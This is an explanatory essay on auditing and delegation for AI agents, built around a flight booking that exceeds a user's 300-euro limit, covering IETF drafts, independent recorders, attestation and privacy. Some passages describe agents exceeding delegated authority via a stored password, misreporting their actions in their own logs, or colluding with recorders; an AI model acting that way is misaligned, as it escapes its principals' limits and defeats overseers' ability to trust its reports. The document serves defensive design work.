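Checking a longer chain takes more time, but the measured increase is small. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes a prototype that processed 1,200 requests, with chains of up to three delegations. Each additional delegation added about 14 milliseconds because the prototype had to check another signature, the permissions and the expiry time. For some requests, it also checked an entry on a blockchain. Half of all requests took less than about 34 milliseconds from start to finish, and 95 percent took less than about 197.

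At that rate, two levels of delegation would add around 28 milliseconds to Dana's payment, which she wouldn't notice. But every request in the batch passed its checks, so the figures measure how fast the prototype processes valid chains, not how well it catches forged ones.

*AIP* used real web requests and a real language model, but ran everything on one machine. Its tests therefore measure signing and checking but not the delays between companies, which may well matter more. The draft by Prasad and colleagues contains no measurements, but one can count the requests. With one server for everything, the booking needs three requests: two for the assistant to start the workflow and one for the booking agent to extend it. With three servers that don't accept each other's tokens, it needs two more to translate tokens, for a total of five. If each request took 50 milliseconds, the booking would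 spend a quarter of a second waiting for servers.

### A valid chain with a bad instruction

If every signature in Dana's case is correct, Carol has good evidence that the assistant passed the job to the booking agent and that the booking agent asked to pay. But by default the step proofs don't cover the separate message with the assistant's instructions, so they don't show whether it included the 300-euro limit. Prasad and colleagues state that a valid chain doesn't make the content of a request safe or correct. They leave what the agents produced, and how they computed it, to two companion drafts.

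The chain also contains nothing signed by Dana. It begins with the assistant, and the server uses its own rules to identify her as the user. Evidence that she approved the assistant has to come from elsewhere, such as a consent screen or a signed payment mandate.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) starts the chain earlier, with a delegation that must come from a human user. Each later delegation must come from the recipient of the one before. The scheme also records more, since each token contains the permitted actions, a description of the purpose in ordinary language and the hash of the previous token. The signed chain could therefore include "Book a flight for under 300 euros", but someone would still have to judge whether a 290-euro flight on the wrong day fits those words.

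An agent may also have another way to reach the account. If Dana once gave the assistant her bank password, the assistant could get a valid delegation for 300 euros and then log in as her to spend 1,900. Checking the delegation would show that it was genuine, but not that the payment relied on it. Reece therefore wants test results reported only as showing that the delegation presented was valid, never that it governed the action. To rule out the other route, Alice's company would have to keep such passwords away from the agent, or the bank would have to refuse them when an agent uses them.

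### Keeping the proofs until January

Dana bought the ticket in October and complains in January. The tokens expired within minutes, but P1 and P2 have to last until someone needs them. Prasad and colleagues recommend that servers keep the proofs for the life of the longest-lived token plus an audit period that each company chooses. If the bank chose 30 days, the proofs are gone. Carol may still have a copy of the final token with C2 in it, but she can't reconstruct P2 from a hash. She can only use the hash to check a copy that someone else kept.

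That copy also has to be exact. The hash covers the signed text as the booking agent sent it, so storing only the individual fields loses the evidence. The bank also needs the old public keys and a record of which agent each one belonged to.

Alice's and Bob's companies should keep their own copies of the proofs, so that Bob's company doesn't depend on the bank to prove that it passed on what it received. If both the server and the signer have deleted a proof, the chain is only as reliable as the server that confirmed it.

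### Work that branches

Each token describes one path, but agents often do several things for the same job. Suppose the booking agent first asks an airline's agent for the fare and then charges Dana's account. It uses the assistant's token to get a separate token for each request:

```
seed → C1  assistant
        ├→ C2a  booking agent asks the airline's agent
        └→ C2b  booking agent asks the payment service
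```

Both tokens list the assistant and the booking agent, and neither refers to the other. An investigator who starts from the payment sees a complete and valid chain with no sign of the airline. Prasad and colleagues warn that a token can be valid without being the only one that continues from a given step.

The investigator can search for other tokens with the identifier `w58` if the operators of the servers involved kept their records and will share them. Times and shared commitments then help put the requests in order. If the booking agent sends the same service two requests at once, it must give each its own request number, or the server will normally reject the second.

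Even when an investigator has both branches, the draft has no way to record how one affected the other. Suppose the airline's agent quoted 190 euros by mistake, and the booking agent went ahead with the purchase because of that quote. No hash connects C2a to C2b, so the investigator has to find the connection in the booking agent's own records.

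## Recording delegations and actions for an auditor

The booking agent's own records matter because tokens can't replace them. A token for Dana's account expires within minutes, and even a preserved one shows only what its holder was allowed to do. The token that let the agent pay looks the same whether the agent bought a 290-euro ticket, a 1,900-euro ticket or nothing. Signed hand-overs make the delegation chain harder to forge, but they also record only permissions.

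An auditor who investigates Dana's complaint in January also needs to know what she asked for, what each agent told the next, and what the bank did. This requires audit records, which are structured entries about instructions, delegations, actions and permission changes, kept for later review.

### What cloud platforms already log

Large cloud platforms already record some delegations. On Google Cloud, programs usually run under service accounts, which are identities for software, and one service account can obtain temporary credentials for another. Google calls this impersonation, but it is delegation in the terms used here, because the audit log can name both parties. A log entry names the account that made the request. It can also include a field called `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`, which lists the identities behind the request in order of delegation.

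In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a person or program can temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions. Whoever takes on a role can attach a source identity to the session, and an administrator can require this. Nobody can change the source identity once the session has begun. If they then use that role to take on a second, the source identity carries over and appears in the activity log for both.

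Suppose Bob's company keeps the key for signing payments in one of these clouds. The fare buyer takes on the booking agent's identity, and then a "payments" identity that may read the key. The two logs would look roughly like this:

```
Google Cloud
10:41  read payment key   caller: payments
       delegation history: fare buyer, booking agent

AWS
10:41  read payment key   caller: payments
       source identity: fare-buyer-92ae
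```

Google's entry includes the step in between. The AWS entry has only one name, so an investigator has to look up the separate entries for each change of role to find out how the fare buyer reached the payments role.

Both logs record only what happens in the provider's own services. The charge goes to Carol's bank, so Bob's cloud log would show that the fare buyer read the key at 10:41, but not that it spent 1,900 euros a minute later. The log also wouldn't include Alice's assistant, Dana or the price limit unless somebody at Bob's company added them.

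### Four kinds of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz want records that continue from one company to the next. Their draft distinguishes an agent's dealings with people, such as prompts and approvals, from its dealings with other systems, such as payments and calls to other agents. An auditor has to connect records of both to tell whether a payment was what the user wanted.

They propose four types of record:

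| Record | What it captures | Example from Dana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, including conversation between agents | Dana asks for a flight under 300 euros |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and with which limits | The assistant lets the booking agent pay |
| Action | What a program did, at the point where it took effect | The bank charges Dana's account |
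| Authorization transition | A change in what a party may do, and what triggered it | Dana approves payments by the assistant |

The last type exists because permissions change while agents work. A user may approve something extra, a token exchange may narrow the scope, and access may expire. Each transition record contains the permissions before and after the change, the event that triggered it and the party responsible. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment. If Dana cancelled the assistant's access just before the booking agent paid, the auditor could see that in the records but not in either agent's token.

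The user's side records interactions, the agents record delegations and actions, and services such as the bank record the requests they receive. A shared trace identifier links all the records of one job, and each record can also refer to an earlier one, its parent. Programs would pass this information along with their requests, either in web request headers or in an extra claim in the token. Existing standards for tracing web requests could serve as a basis, but they would need fields for identity, delegation and permissions. No central system joins the records, so a company that drops the identifier breaks the link between them.

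Nobody may remove or reorder earlier actors in the delegation records, much as McGuinness proposes for tokens. A record of a handover between companies must also contain enough detail for an auditor on one side to understand it without access to the other side's systems.

The records contain a simple list of the actors, while the token contains the chain that a server or the actors have signed. Unlike Prasad and colleagues, Kühlewind and Birkholz accept having two lists and say that a future specification should define how to reconcile them. An auditor who has only the action record has the actors' names without the signatures behind them, and can get those signatures only if someone also kept the evidence from the token.

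Parts of the design are unfinished. The field names are placeholders, and the draft lists the formats as possible future work. Its text makes a human user the subject of every token issued for a job, but its example token has the agent as the subject.

### Where the 300-euro limit disappeared

Suppose the assistant dropped the limit when it rewrote Dana's request. The main records of her booking, in simplified form, would be:

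```
trace: trip-17

id      time   type         parties                     content                    parent
int-1   10:36  interaction  Dana → assistant            "Lisbon, under 300 euros"  -
auth-1  10:37  transition   Dana, for the assistant     no access → pay            int-1
del-1   10:38  delegation   assistant → booking agent   pay, until 11:00           int-1
int-2   10:38  interaction  assistant → booking agent   "Book a flight to Lisbon"  int-1
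act-1   10:42  action       booking agent → bank        charge 1,900 EUR           int-2
```

The auditor starts with the charge and follows the parents back from `act-1` to `int-2` to `int-1`. Dana's message contains the limit but the assistant's doesn't, so the limit was lost at Alice's company between 10:36 and 10:38.

The delegation record supports this. In the draft's format, it would look like this:

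```json
{
  "event_id": "del-1",
  "trace_id": "trip-17",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-14T10:38:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "alice.example/assistant" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "bob.example/booking-agent" },
  "scope": ["pay"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-10-14T11:00:00Z" }
}
```

The assistant could have put the limit under `constraints`. The draft's example has only an expiry time there, so Alice's and Bob's companies would have to agree on a field such as `max_price` and on what it covers. (Does a limit of 300 euros include baggage fees?)

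Other explanations for the same charge would leave different records:

| What went wrong | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| The assistant dropped the limit | The limit is in `int-1` but not in `int-2` |
| The booking agent ignored the limit | The limit is in both messages, and the charge exceeds it |
| A fare supplier quoted the wrong price | The limit is in both messages, and another interaction record contains a quote of 190 euros |
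| Dana had lifted the limit herself | An earlier message from Dana says that she must be in Lisbon by Friday, whatever it costs |

The last two rows are harder than they look because a charge based on a wrong quote has two causes, the assistant's instruction and the supplier's answer, but each example record in the draft has room for only one parent. If the booking agent's side records the instruction as the parent, the auditor has to find the quote by searching for the trace identifier and comparing times. This is still better than two token branches that don't refer to each other, as long as the supplier's answer is in the records.

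In the last row, Dana's earlier message may not carry the identifier `trip-17`. She sent it an hour before she asked for a flight, perhaps while talking to the assistant about her calendar. An auditor who looks only at records marked `trip-17` would conclude that the assistant had lost a limit that Dana had in fact lifted.

A bigger weakness is that the whole argument depends on `int-1`. Dana probably typed her request into an app that belongs to Alice's company, which is at fault according to the records. If the company deleted "under 300 euros" from `int-1`, Dana would seem never to have set a limit. Kühlewind and Birkholz make users responsible for stating their intent in a verifiable form, which can be a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. A plain prompt in Alice's database would not be enough here. Dana would need a copy that Alice's company can't change, such as a signed payment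 mandate or a record made by someone else.

### A recorder that is independent of the agent

The same problem arises at every step if agents write their own records. An agent that runs on a language model may describe its work wrongly, and an attacker who controls the agent can make it write anything. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore treat the agent as untrusted. They accept that its logs can be useful for monitoring, but the logs can't by themselves prove to an outsider what the agent did.

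In one proposed architecture, a separate auditing service monitors the agent's inputs and outputs, including prompts, tool calls, the start of sub-agents and the end of a run. It converts these events to a standard format and signs the records with its own key. The bank's records provide a further check because they describe the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If the booking agent's log shows a payment of 290 euros and the bank's shows 1,900, the auditor has reason to doubt the agent's log first.

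A recorder can be independent of the agent and still belong to the agent's owner. Kühlewind and Birkholz let one process run the agent and record it because this is simpler to deploy, but they warn that the agent and recorder may then collude. Their remedies are to use an independent recorder or to register the records with an outside service so that nobody can deny them later. For Dana, a recorder run by Bob's company would give good protection against a confused booking agent but not much against the company itself.

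In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, Sato (2026) argues for separating the recorder from the company too. He is promoting his own draft, in which a "governance kernel" creates and signs the records independently of both the agent and its operator, so that neither can suppress them. The kernel would have to run in an environment that outsiders can check. Bob's company would still have to install the kernel, and could run a second booking agent without one. To prevent this, someone outside the company, such as Carol's bank, would have to refuse requests from agents that lack such a recorder.

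Companies could also exchange records directly. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an option where each agent has its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. Alice's company would then have a copy of what Bob's agent recorded at 10:38, so Bob's company couldn't quietly rewrite the record in January. They note that this requires more trust than an external store, because the owner of each agent also runs its store. It would help Dana little if both companies wanted to get rid of the same record.

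### Attestation and transparency logs

A company can also strengthen a record with attestation, a transparency log, or both. Attestation supports the claim that the record is authentic. A transparency log shows that the record existed at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since.

An attestation can be as simple as a signature by the agent or service that made the record. Remote attestation provides stronger evidence, because it also covers the software that produced the record. For the recorder at Bob's company, it would work roughly like this:

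1. The machine that runs the recorder produces evidence about its own software and configuration, typically including a hash signed by a key in the hardware.
2. A verifier compares the evidence with the values it expects for an unmodified recorder.
3. The verifier issues a signed result, and the recorder attaches the result, or a reference to it, to its records.

If Bob's company had installed a modified recorder that left prices out of messages, the comparison in step 2 should fail. When no evidence is available, the record can include that fact, since an auditor may want to ask why. But a valid attestation does not show that the message was true or that the record is complete, because an unmodified recorder will still record a wrong fare and can't stop Bob's company from deleting the record afterwards.

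A transparency log is a list to which its operator can only add entries. The auditing service signs a record and submits it, and the log returns a receipt that proves the record's place in the list. All readers must be able to see the same history, so the operator can't show one version to Dana and another to Bob's company. The log can store a hash of the record instead of its text.

Suppose Bob's company registers `int-2` in October and edits it in December to remove the price limit. The edited text no longer matches the receipt. If the company deletes the record instead, the log still shows that a record existed, although nobody can recover the text from its hash. The log doesn't protect against a company that registers a false record in the first place, because a false record also gets a valid receipt.

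Much of the benefit therefore comes from registering records early. At 10:43 on the day of the booking, nobody at Bob's company knows that Dana will complain, so nobody has a reason to remove the limit from the record. By January they know about the complaint and have a reason to remove it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want auditing services to register important records before those records leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

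The attestation methods come from the IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) group, and the log designs come from its Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) group. A company that needs protection against a compromised verifier or log would have the evidence checked a second time against independent reference values, and would register its records with several logs and compare them.

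### What the design does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve. The first is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened when a request reached it. Carol's bank will record the charge for its own reasons, but a fare supplier might not record its quote. Bob's recorder would then have the only record, and the supplier could dispute it.

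The second is collusion among the operators of all the roles. The bank's records or the receipts from an outside log might contradict Alice's and Bob's companies if only those two colluded. But if every company and auditing service agreed on a false history, Dana would have only the records she had kept herself.

The third is the alignment of the language model behind the agent, meaning whether the model pursues what its user wants. The records might prove that the booking agent received the limit and exceeded it, but they wouldn't make the next booking agent respect the limit.

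Kühlewind and Birkholz also leave it to others to use the records to stop a payment in progress. Their architecture is for reconstructing events afterwards, so at most it can help Dana get a refund.

### What SARC requires for each action

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes an enforcement system that checks an agent's actions against declared rules while the agent runs and logs every check. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. Each constraint has a source (such as a law or a contract), a class, a test, a point at which the system applies the test, and a response. Dana's limit could be a hard constraint, which nobody may violate. Before each payment, the system would check that the price was at most 300 euros and block the payment if it wasn't.

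A log entry in Besanson's formal definition has seven parts:

- the state before the action
- the action
- the state after it
- the reward, which can be any measure of how well the action served the agent's goal
- what the agent observed
- the constraints that the system evaluated, with their outcomes
- the attribution

The attribution has to lead to a chain of principals and agents, such as Dana, the assistant and the booking agent. They must all have some authority in common. If Dana may spend anything, the assistant may spend 300 euros and the booking agent may spend 5,000 euros of its customers' money, their shared authority is to spend up to 300 euros. Every action is supposed to stay within this shared authority.

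Compared with the action record of Kühlewind and Birkholz, a SARC entry contains more about the checks and less about how the job began:

| What an auditor may ask | Kühlewind and Birkholz's action record | SARC log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Actor, user and list of delegations | Attribution |
| What happened? | Operation and target | Action, with the state before and after |
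| What was allowed? | Scope and expiry time | Authority shared by the whole chain |
| Which rules did the system check? | No field in the example | Every applicable constraint and its outcome |
| Which instruction led to this? | Parent identifier | No separate field |

Besanson wrote a program that compares a log with the declared constraints. It checks that the system evaluated every applicable constraint at a suitable point and responded as declared, and that the attribution is complete. The number of checks grows with the number of log entries times the number of constraints, so five actions and twenty constraints need about a hundred. The program doesn't need the language model or its prompts. Besanson ran it on all the SARC logs from a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. When the tests for the constraints were exact, the system let no violation of a hard constraint through.

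For Dana, the hard part comes earlier, when somebody has to turn "under 300 euros" into a constraint. If the assistant dropped the limit before anyone declared it, the system would have no price rule to check. The log would still match the specification, and the auditor would have to read Dana's original message to see what was missing. Besanson acknowledges that a system can be auditable against the wrong specification.

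The attribution check wouldn't catch the problem either. As Besanson defines it, the check tests whether the parties share any authority, so shared authority for 300 euros is enough to pass. To catch a charge of 1,900 euros, the specification needs a constraint on the amount.

But SARC offers a useful rule about where to put the limit. Besanson considers prompt instructions acceptable for mild preferences but far too weak for hard constraints, because the model may reinterpret them. By that standard, the assistant's message saying "under 300 euros" would not have been a proper limit even if it had arrived intact. The limit belongs in the code that makes payments or in a separate system around it. A company could use both kinds of record, with SARC's checks to stop the charge and the interaction records to show whether the right limit reached those checks.

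### The proposal at the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz announced the first version of their draft in May 2026, along with a charter for a new IETF working group called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). New groups often begin with a "Birds of a Feather" session, which IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session with an expected attendance of 100, and Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined as a third proponent. According to the request, only the data model for the records would be entirely new technology, and everything else would adapt existing standards.

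The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason. The session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and Flanagan counts it among the events there that dealt with identifying agents. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. Jonathan Rosenberg was to present a use case for ordinary users and Warren Kumari one for companies that set up cloud services. It is unclear whether the session led to a working group.

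Overlap with other groups was a concern from the start. Thomas Fossati saw quite a lot of it with the groups for OAuth, workload identity, attestation and transparency logs. He thought this was "both good and bad" and suggested telling them about the proposal. In response, Birkholz (2026) sent the charter to the attestation and transparency groups. The OAuth group also received it, with a note from Kühlewind and Birkholz that the work would probably depend on that group's standards for delegation.

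Fossati also asked whether the new group would define its own kinds of identity. In a reply to Brooks (2026), who had asked how agents would prove who they are, Kühlewind said clearly that it would not, and added a sentence to the charter saying so.

That settles the question of identity better than the question of overlap with the OAuth group's work. The September draft still lists a format for delegation chains inside tokens as possible work, and names the `act` claim and the proposal by Prasad and colleagues as candidates. The OAuth group is already discussing several such formats. If a second group took up the same task, developers could end up with one chain for access and a slightly different one for audits.

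Sweeney (2026), who is building a tool for delegating credentials, objected that many services don't use OAuth. An agent that shops for a consumer may log in to dozens of retail sites, some of which identify it only by a session cookie, a small piece of data that a website uses to keep track of who has logged in. Sweeney asked for evidence that works with any login method, and for guidance on chains in which one hop relies on a cookie or a fixed key.

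Kühlewind (2026) replied that combining delegation chains was outside the scope of the work, but agreed that login methods other than OAuth might be worth considering. The charter mentions OAuth because it is an IETF technology, but Kühlewind thought the architecture should work with other methods too.

This is plausible for Bob's records, since his recorder can log that the booking agent ordered a ticket whether the agent used a token or a cookie to log in. It is harder for the airline. Under the architecture, services should tie each record to the agent's workload credential, but a website that receives only a cookie has no such credential. If the booking agent used Dana's login, the airline would record that Dana bought the ticket, and only Bob's recorder could show otherwise.

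## Limiting what the record reveals about users

The records that would settle Dana's complaint also contain a lot about Dana. In Flanagan's comparison, an observer might learn that a traveller visited several airline websites, or that the traveller told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No party to the transaction necessarily needs all of those details.

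Suppose Dana told the assistant that she has to keep refrigerated medicine with her, that she would pay up to 300 euros, and that she was going to an interview her employer didn't know about. The airline may need to know about the medicine, and an investigator needs the price limit. Nobody outside Alice's company needs to know about the interview. But all three facts are in one message, and an investigator has to read that message to find out whether Dana set a limit.

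### What a complete chain gives away

A delegation chain reveals a good deal even without the messages. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that a shared trace identifier reveals that a job exists and roughly how big it is. The list of actors shows who took part earlier, and the records' references to their parents show how they divided the work. Operators of ordinary request-tracing systems already use such data to plan capacity and profile accounts, and attackers use it for reconnaissance.

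The actors' names can also reveal the purpose of the job. If the job had reached the assistant through a clinic's agent, Carol's bank would learn something about Dana's health from the list of actors alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete audit trail may also include health, legal or financial information about people who had no part in the job, and that showing it to an auditor may break the rules the audit is meant to check. Dana's interviewer, whose name was in her calendar, would be one of these people.

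### Showing each recipient less of the chain

The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues, in which agents sign their own hand-overs, offers three levels of disclosure. If the fare buyer makes the payment under its own name, the bank's token could list:

```
Full disclosure     assistant, booking agent, fare buyer
Subset disclosure   assistant, fare buyer      (one possible selection)
Actor-only          fare buyer
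```

The paper's example for full disclosure is an emergency change to critical infrastructure, where the deployment software needs a record showing that an engineer started the change, an incident commander approved it and a security officer signed off. Actor-only disclosure suits a bank's internal pipeline for large transfers, where the fraud check needs confirmation that the sanctions check called it but no information about the rest of the pipeline.

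Subset disclosure is meant for work such as a confidential takeover, in which the chief executive may see more of the chain than the departments that contributed to it. But the last department handles the chief executive's token and can read it, so the server can't include any name that this department isn't allowed to know. Prasad and colleagues leave encrypted disclosure, which would solve this problem, to future work.

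The first actor chooses the level for the whole job. Under subset disclosure, the authorization server can still select different names to show each recipient. It must also keep hidden names out of the token's other fields, including the subject.

The server sees every actor that exchanges a token with it, so an investigator can recover the hidden names from its records. The signatures are weaker evidence than under full disclosure, though, because each actor signs only the part of the chain it could see. With actor-only disclosure, the fare buyer would sign a list containing only the booking agent and itself. If the server later named the wrong assistant, nothing in that list would contradict it, and the investigator would need the step proof that the real assistant signed.

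### Decisions that depend on the path

Under the ordinary token exchange standard, Carol's payment service has to ignore prior actors when it makes a decision. Prasad and colleagues instead let a service base its decision on whatever part of the chain it can see, so hiding any of the chain withholds information the service could use.

Suppose the bank has two rules. Payments over 1,000 euros must have gone through an approved assistant, and no payment may involve a certain reseller with a record of fraud. Subset disclosure is enough for the first rule, because the server can include the assistant's name, but not for the second, because a missing name may be hidden. The draft forbids recipients to guess at hidden actors or at the length of the chain. To exclude the reseller, the bank therefore needs the full chain or has to leave the decision to a server that has it. That works well if the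 bank runs the server, but if Bob's company runs it, the bank would rely on that company to enforce a rule against Bob's own supplier.

A zero-knowledge proof might avoid the choice. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) defines the operation as:

```
π ← Prove(pp, x, w)
```

Here x is the public statement, w is the private data that supports it, pp is the set of public parameters and π is the proof. For Dana, x might be "this payment of 290 euros is within the customer's limit", and w would include her limit of 300 euros. The bank could check π without learning the limit. Dana might also want to hide the limit from Bob's company, since a seller who knows her budget has little reason to offer her a ticket for 200 euros.

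The work is a proof of concept that draws on an existing prototype. Proving something about a whole chain is harder, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, because several issuers take part, each hand-over may narrow the permissions, and some permissions can't be reduced to a range of numbers. "Under 300 euros" is easy to express in a proof, unlike "a flight that gets me there in time for my meeting". Nobody has yet established which properties of a chain can be proved, or whether the proofs would be fast enough for an audit.

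### Hiding names and content in the records

Audit records may last for years, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to make them less revealing.

One way to limit what the record reveals is to use pairwise identifiers, which give the same person or job a different name at each service. Bob's company might know the booking as `b-90` and the bank might know it as `c-31`, so the two can't match their records by identifier. An investigator can't either without the table that links the names, so whoever issued them has to keep that table and be willing to share it. Prasad and colleagues recommend pairwise names for people and agents but keep one identifier for the job across services, because their chain depends on it. Unlike a permanent customer number, that identifier doesn't link Dana's October flight to her next one.

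Records can also contain hashes of messages instead of the text, which is stored elsewhere under tighter control. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the software that runs the agent hashes each output and signs the record, so an investigator who obtains the text later can check whether it is exactly what the agent released. The investigator still has to obtain the text, possibly from the company under suspicion.

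Someone who has the hash of a short message may be able to work out the message by guessing. If they suspect that it was "Book a flight to [city] for under [amount] euros", they can try 1,000 cities with 5,000 amounts, and an ordinary computer can calculate those five million hashes in seconds. The usual defence is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it and to store that value with the text. Hashing the medicine, the price limit and the interview separately, each with its own random value, would also let Alice's company show an investigator the limit, prove that it was in the October record and keep the rest private. Selective Disclosure JWT, a token standard that Prasad and colleagues allow as an optional addition, works this way.

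Even if a hash completely hides a record's contents, the receipt in a transparency log shows that something happened at a certain time. A competitor who can read the log could count Bob's bookings.

When a delegation record leaves a company, an opaque identifier can replace its list of actors. Alice's company might use a planning agent, a calendar agent and the assistant, but send Bob's company only `x7f2`. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that only the company that created the identifier keep a record of what it stands for. This fits poorly with their rule that nobody may remove earlier actors from delegation records. It also means an investigator has to ask Alice's company which agent to look at if the limit disappeared there.

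Finally, a company can encrypt identifiers or content so that only a named auditor can read them. Of these methods, this one reveals the most to the auditor while revealing the least to everyone else. But somebody has to choose the auditor in October, before there is a complaint, and if the auditor has lost the key by January, the evidence is gone. Dana can't read the record unless the company also encrypts a copy for her.

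The table shows each measure separately for the earlier, simpler booking, in which the booking agent pays. Carol's bank knows who Dana is in every row because it holds her account.

| Measure | Bob's company learns | Carol's bank learns | An auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: everyone gets the complete record | Dana's name, her whole request and the assistant's name | The same, and the booking agent's name | Everything |
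| Bank sees selected actors | The assistant's name | Whichever agents the server selects | Both agents, from the server's records |
| Current actor only | The assistant's name | The booking agent's name | Both agents, from the server's records |
| Pairwise identifiers | A customer and a job under names used only there | Dana's payment, under a different job name | That the two belong together, with the linking table |
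| Hashes in place of content | The message it needs for the job | A hash | The text, if someone kept it |
| Opaque identifier at Alice's company | That Alice's company sent the job | The booking agent's name and `x7f2` | Which agent `x7f2` was, if Alice's company cooperates |
| Encryption to the auditor | The message it needs for the job | What it needs for the payment | Everything, with the key |

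None of this helps if the parties pool their data. Prasad and colleagues say that their disclosure levels don't protect against companies that combine their tokens and logs. If Alice's and Bob's companies both pass their logs to the same data broker, the times and prices will probably be enough to match the logs.

### Whom does the agent represent?

These measures assume that someone can still connect the agent to Dana. People disagree about whether the services the agent visits should be able to make that connection.

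The case for identifying users is that websites bear the losses when something goes wrong. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper from Cloudflare, which protects websites and carries their traffic, argues that a website that sees only an agent loses its direct link to the user but still bears the cost of disputed orders and abused passwords (summarised by Rijo, 2026, in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Blocking every agent stops being practical once most visitors are agents. Cloudflare therefore wants sites to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user behind an agent, as if that user had visited directly. It also wants the agent and its operator to be accountable, since an agent can do things that no user could. For now, it offers its customers a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive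 user without affecting others on the same agent.

The other side argues that a service can control what users do without knowing who they are. Its most detailed proposal also comes from Cloudflare, a year earlier. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) supports having agent platforms sign their requests, but calls extending this to individual users an "unacceptable privacy risk". It describes a credential that would work roughly as follows if Dana's assistant searched a fare website:

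1. Dana signs in to Alice's platform, which vouches for her as one user. She receives a credential for, say, 100 requests.
2. With each request, the assistant sends a random number that it has never used before, and a zero-knowledge proof that some of the 100 requests are left.
3. The website checks the proof and the number, and issues a new credential with one request fewer.

The website can't link one request to the next, and neither the website nor the issuer can tell that the requests came from Dana. The website can still limit her and, if it sees abuse, decline to issue the next credential. In the versions Cloudflare describes, the issuer and the website need the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites that use Cloudflare.

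Flanagan's main worry is that information meant to establish trust in an agent will let services connect a person's activities across contexts. If an operator gives every site the same hashed identifier, it lets sites track Dana even without Dana's name. Anonymous proofs carry a different risk. Cloudflare acknowledges, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*, that once sites can check such proofs, "what gets proven can expand". A site might start by asking for proof of good behaviour and end up requiring an account with a particular company.

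Anonymous credentials seem to suit the search but not the purchase. A site that quotes fares has to stop people from flooding it with requests, and it can do this without identifying Dana. The airline needs a passenger's name anyway. If someone disputes the purchase, an investigator could use an anonymous credential to establish only that a permitted user made the request. A pseudonym that Alice's company can trace to Dana is more useful, provided the company traces it only when there is a dispute.

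In *Know Your Agent*, a consultant's briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) proposes something similar. The service checks the agent operator's signature and what the person allowed, applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation, and sends the person a receipt. The limits also work when an agent uses Dana's own browser and the service can't tell it is dealing with software.

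### How long the companies may keep it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed time limit for keeping such records. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and lets a company keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Under Article 17, people can ask a company to erase their data, but the company may keep what it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Bob's company could therefore refuse to delete the price limit while Dana is demanding 1,900 euros. Article 15 gives Dana a right to a copy of her data, so in January she could ask Alice's company for her original message.

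How much of a delegation chain is "necessary" remains an open question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that neither the GDPR nor the retention rules for US health data and payment cards specify the minimum that would make an autonomous system accountable. Hiding names from the bank can even lead the server to keep more data. Prasad and colleagues expect a server that uses subset disclosure to record what it showed each recipient.

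Alice's company would find it hard to defend keeping the whole record in case of a dispute, because the record includes Dana's medicine. If it hashed the parts of Dana's request separately, it could delete the medicine and the interview soon after the flight, along with their random values. The hashes would stay in the transparency log, where nobody can remove them, but without the random values nobody could test a guess against them. The company would have to keep the price limit until Dana can no longer dispute the charge.

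## Working out who caused a failure

Suppose Alice's company, Bob's company and the bank have all kept their records, and in January an investigator may read them. The investigator can work through Dana's complaint in four steps:

1. Fix the harmful act: what happened, to which account, when and for how much. The best evidence comes from the place where the act took effect, not from the agent's own log.
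2. Recover the chain behind the act, from the program that acted back to Dana.
3. At each link, compare what a party received with what it passed on or did.
4. For every mismatch, ask whether the harm would still have happened if that party had acted correctly.

Dana says she lost 1,900 euros on a flight. Either the ticket cost that much, or it cost less and the bank took too much, and the airline's receipt shows which. People may skip step 1 because Dana seems to have described the act already.

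### Three faults behind one charge

The bank's account service is the program that moves the money. Suppose it misplaces a decimal point and turns a request for 190 euros into a charge of 1,900. Dana's bank statement then looks the same as if the assistant had lost her limit or the booking agent had ignored it. Four records tell these faults apart:

| Record | Fault by the assistant | Fault by the booking agent | Fault by the account service |
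|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's message to the assistant | Under 300 euros | Under 300 euros | Under 300 euros |
| The assistant's message to the booking agent | No limit | Under 300 euros | Under 300 euros |
| The booking agent's request to the bank | 1,900 euros | 1,900 euros | 190 euros |
| The charge | 1,900 euros | 1,900 euros | 1,900 euros |

In each column, the fault lies between the last record that fits Dana's request and the first one that doesn't.

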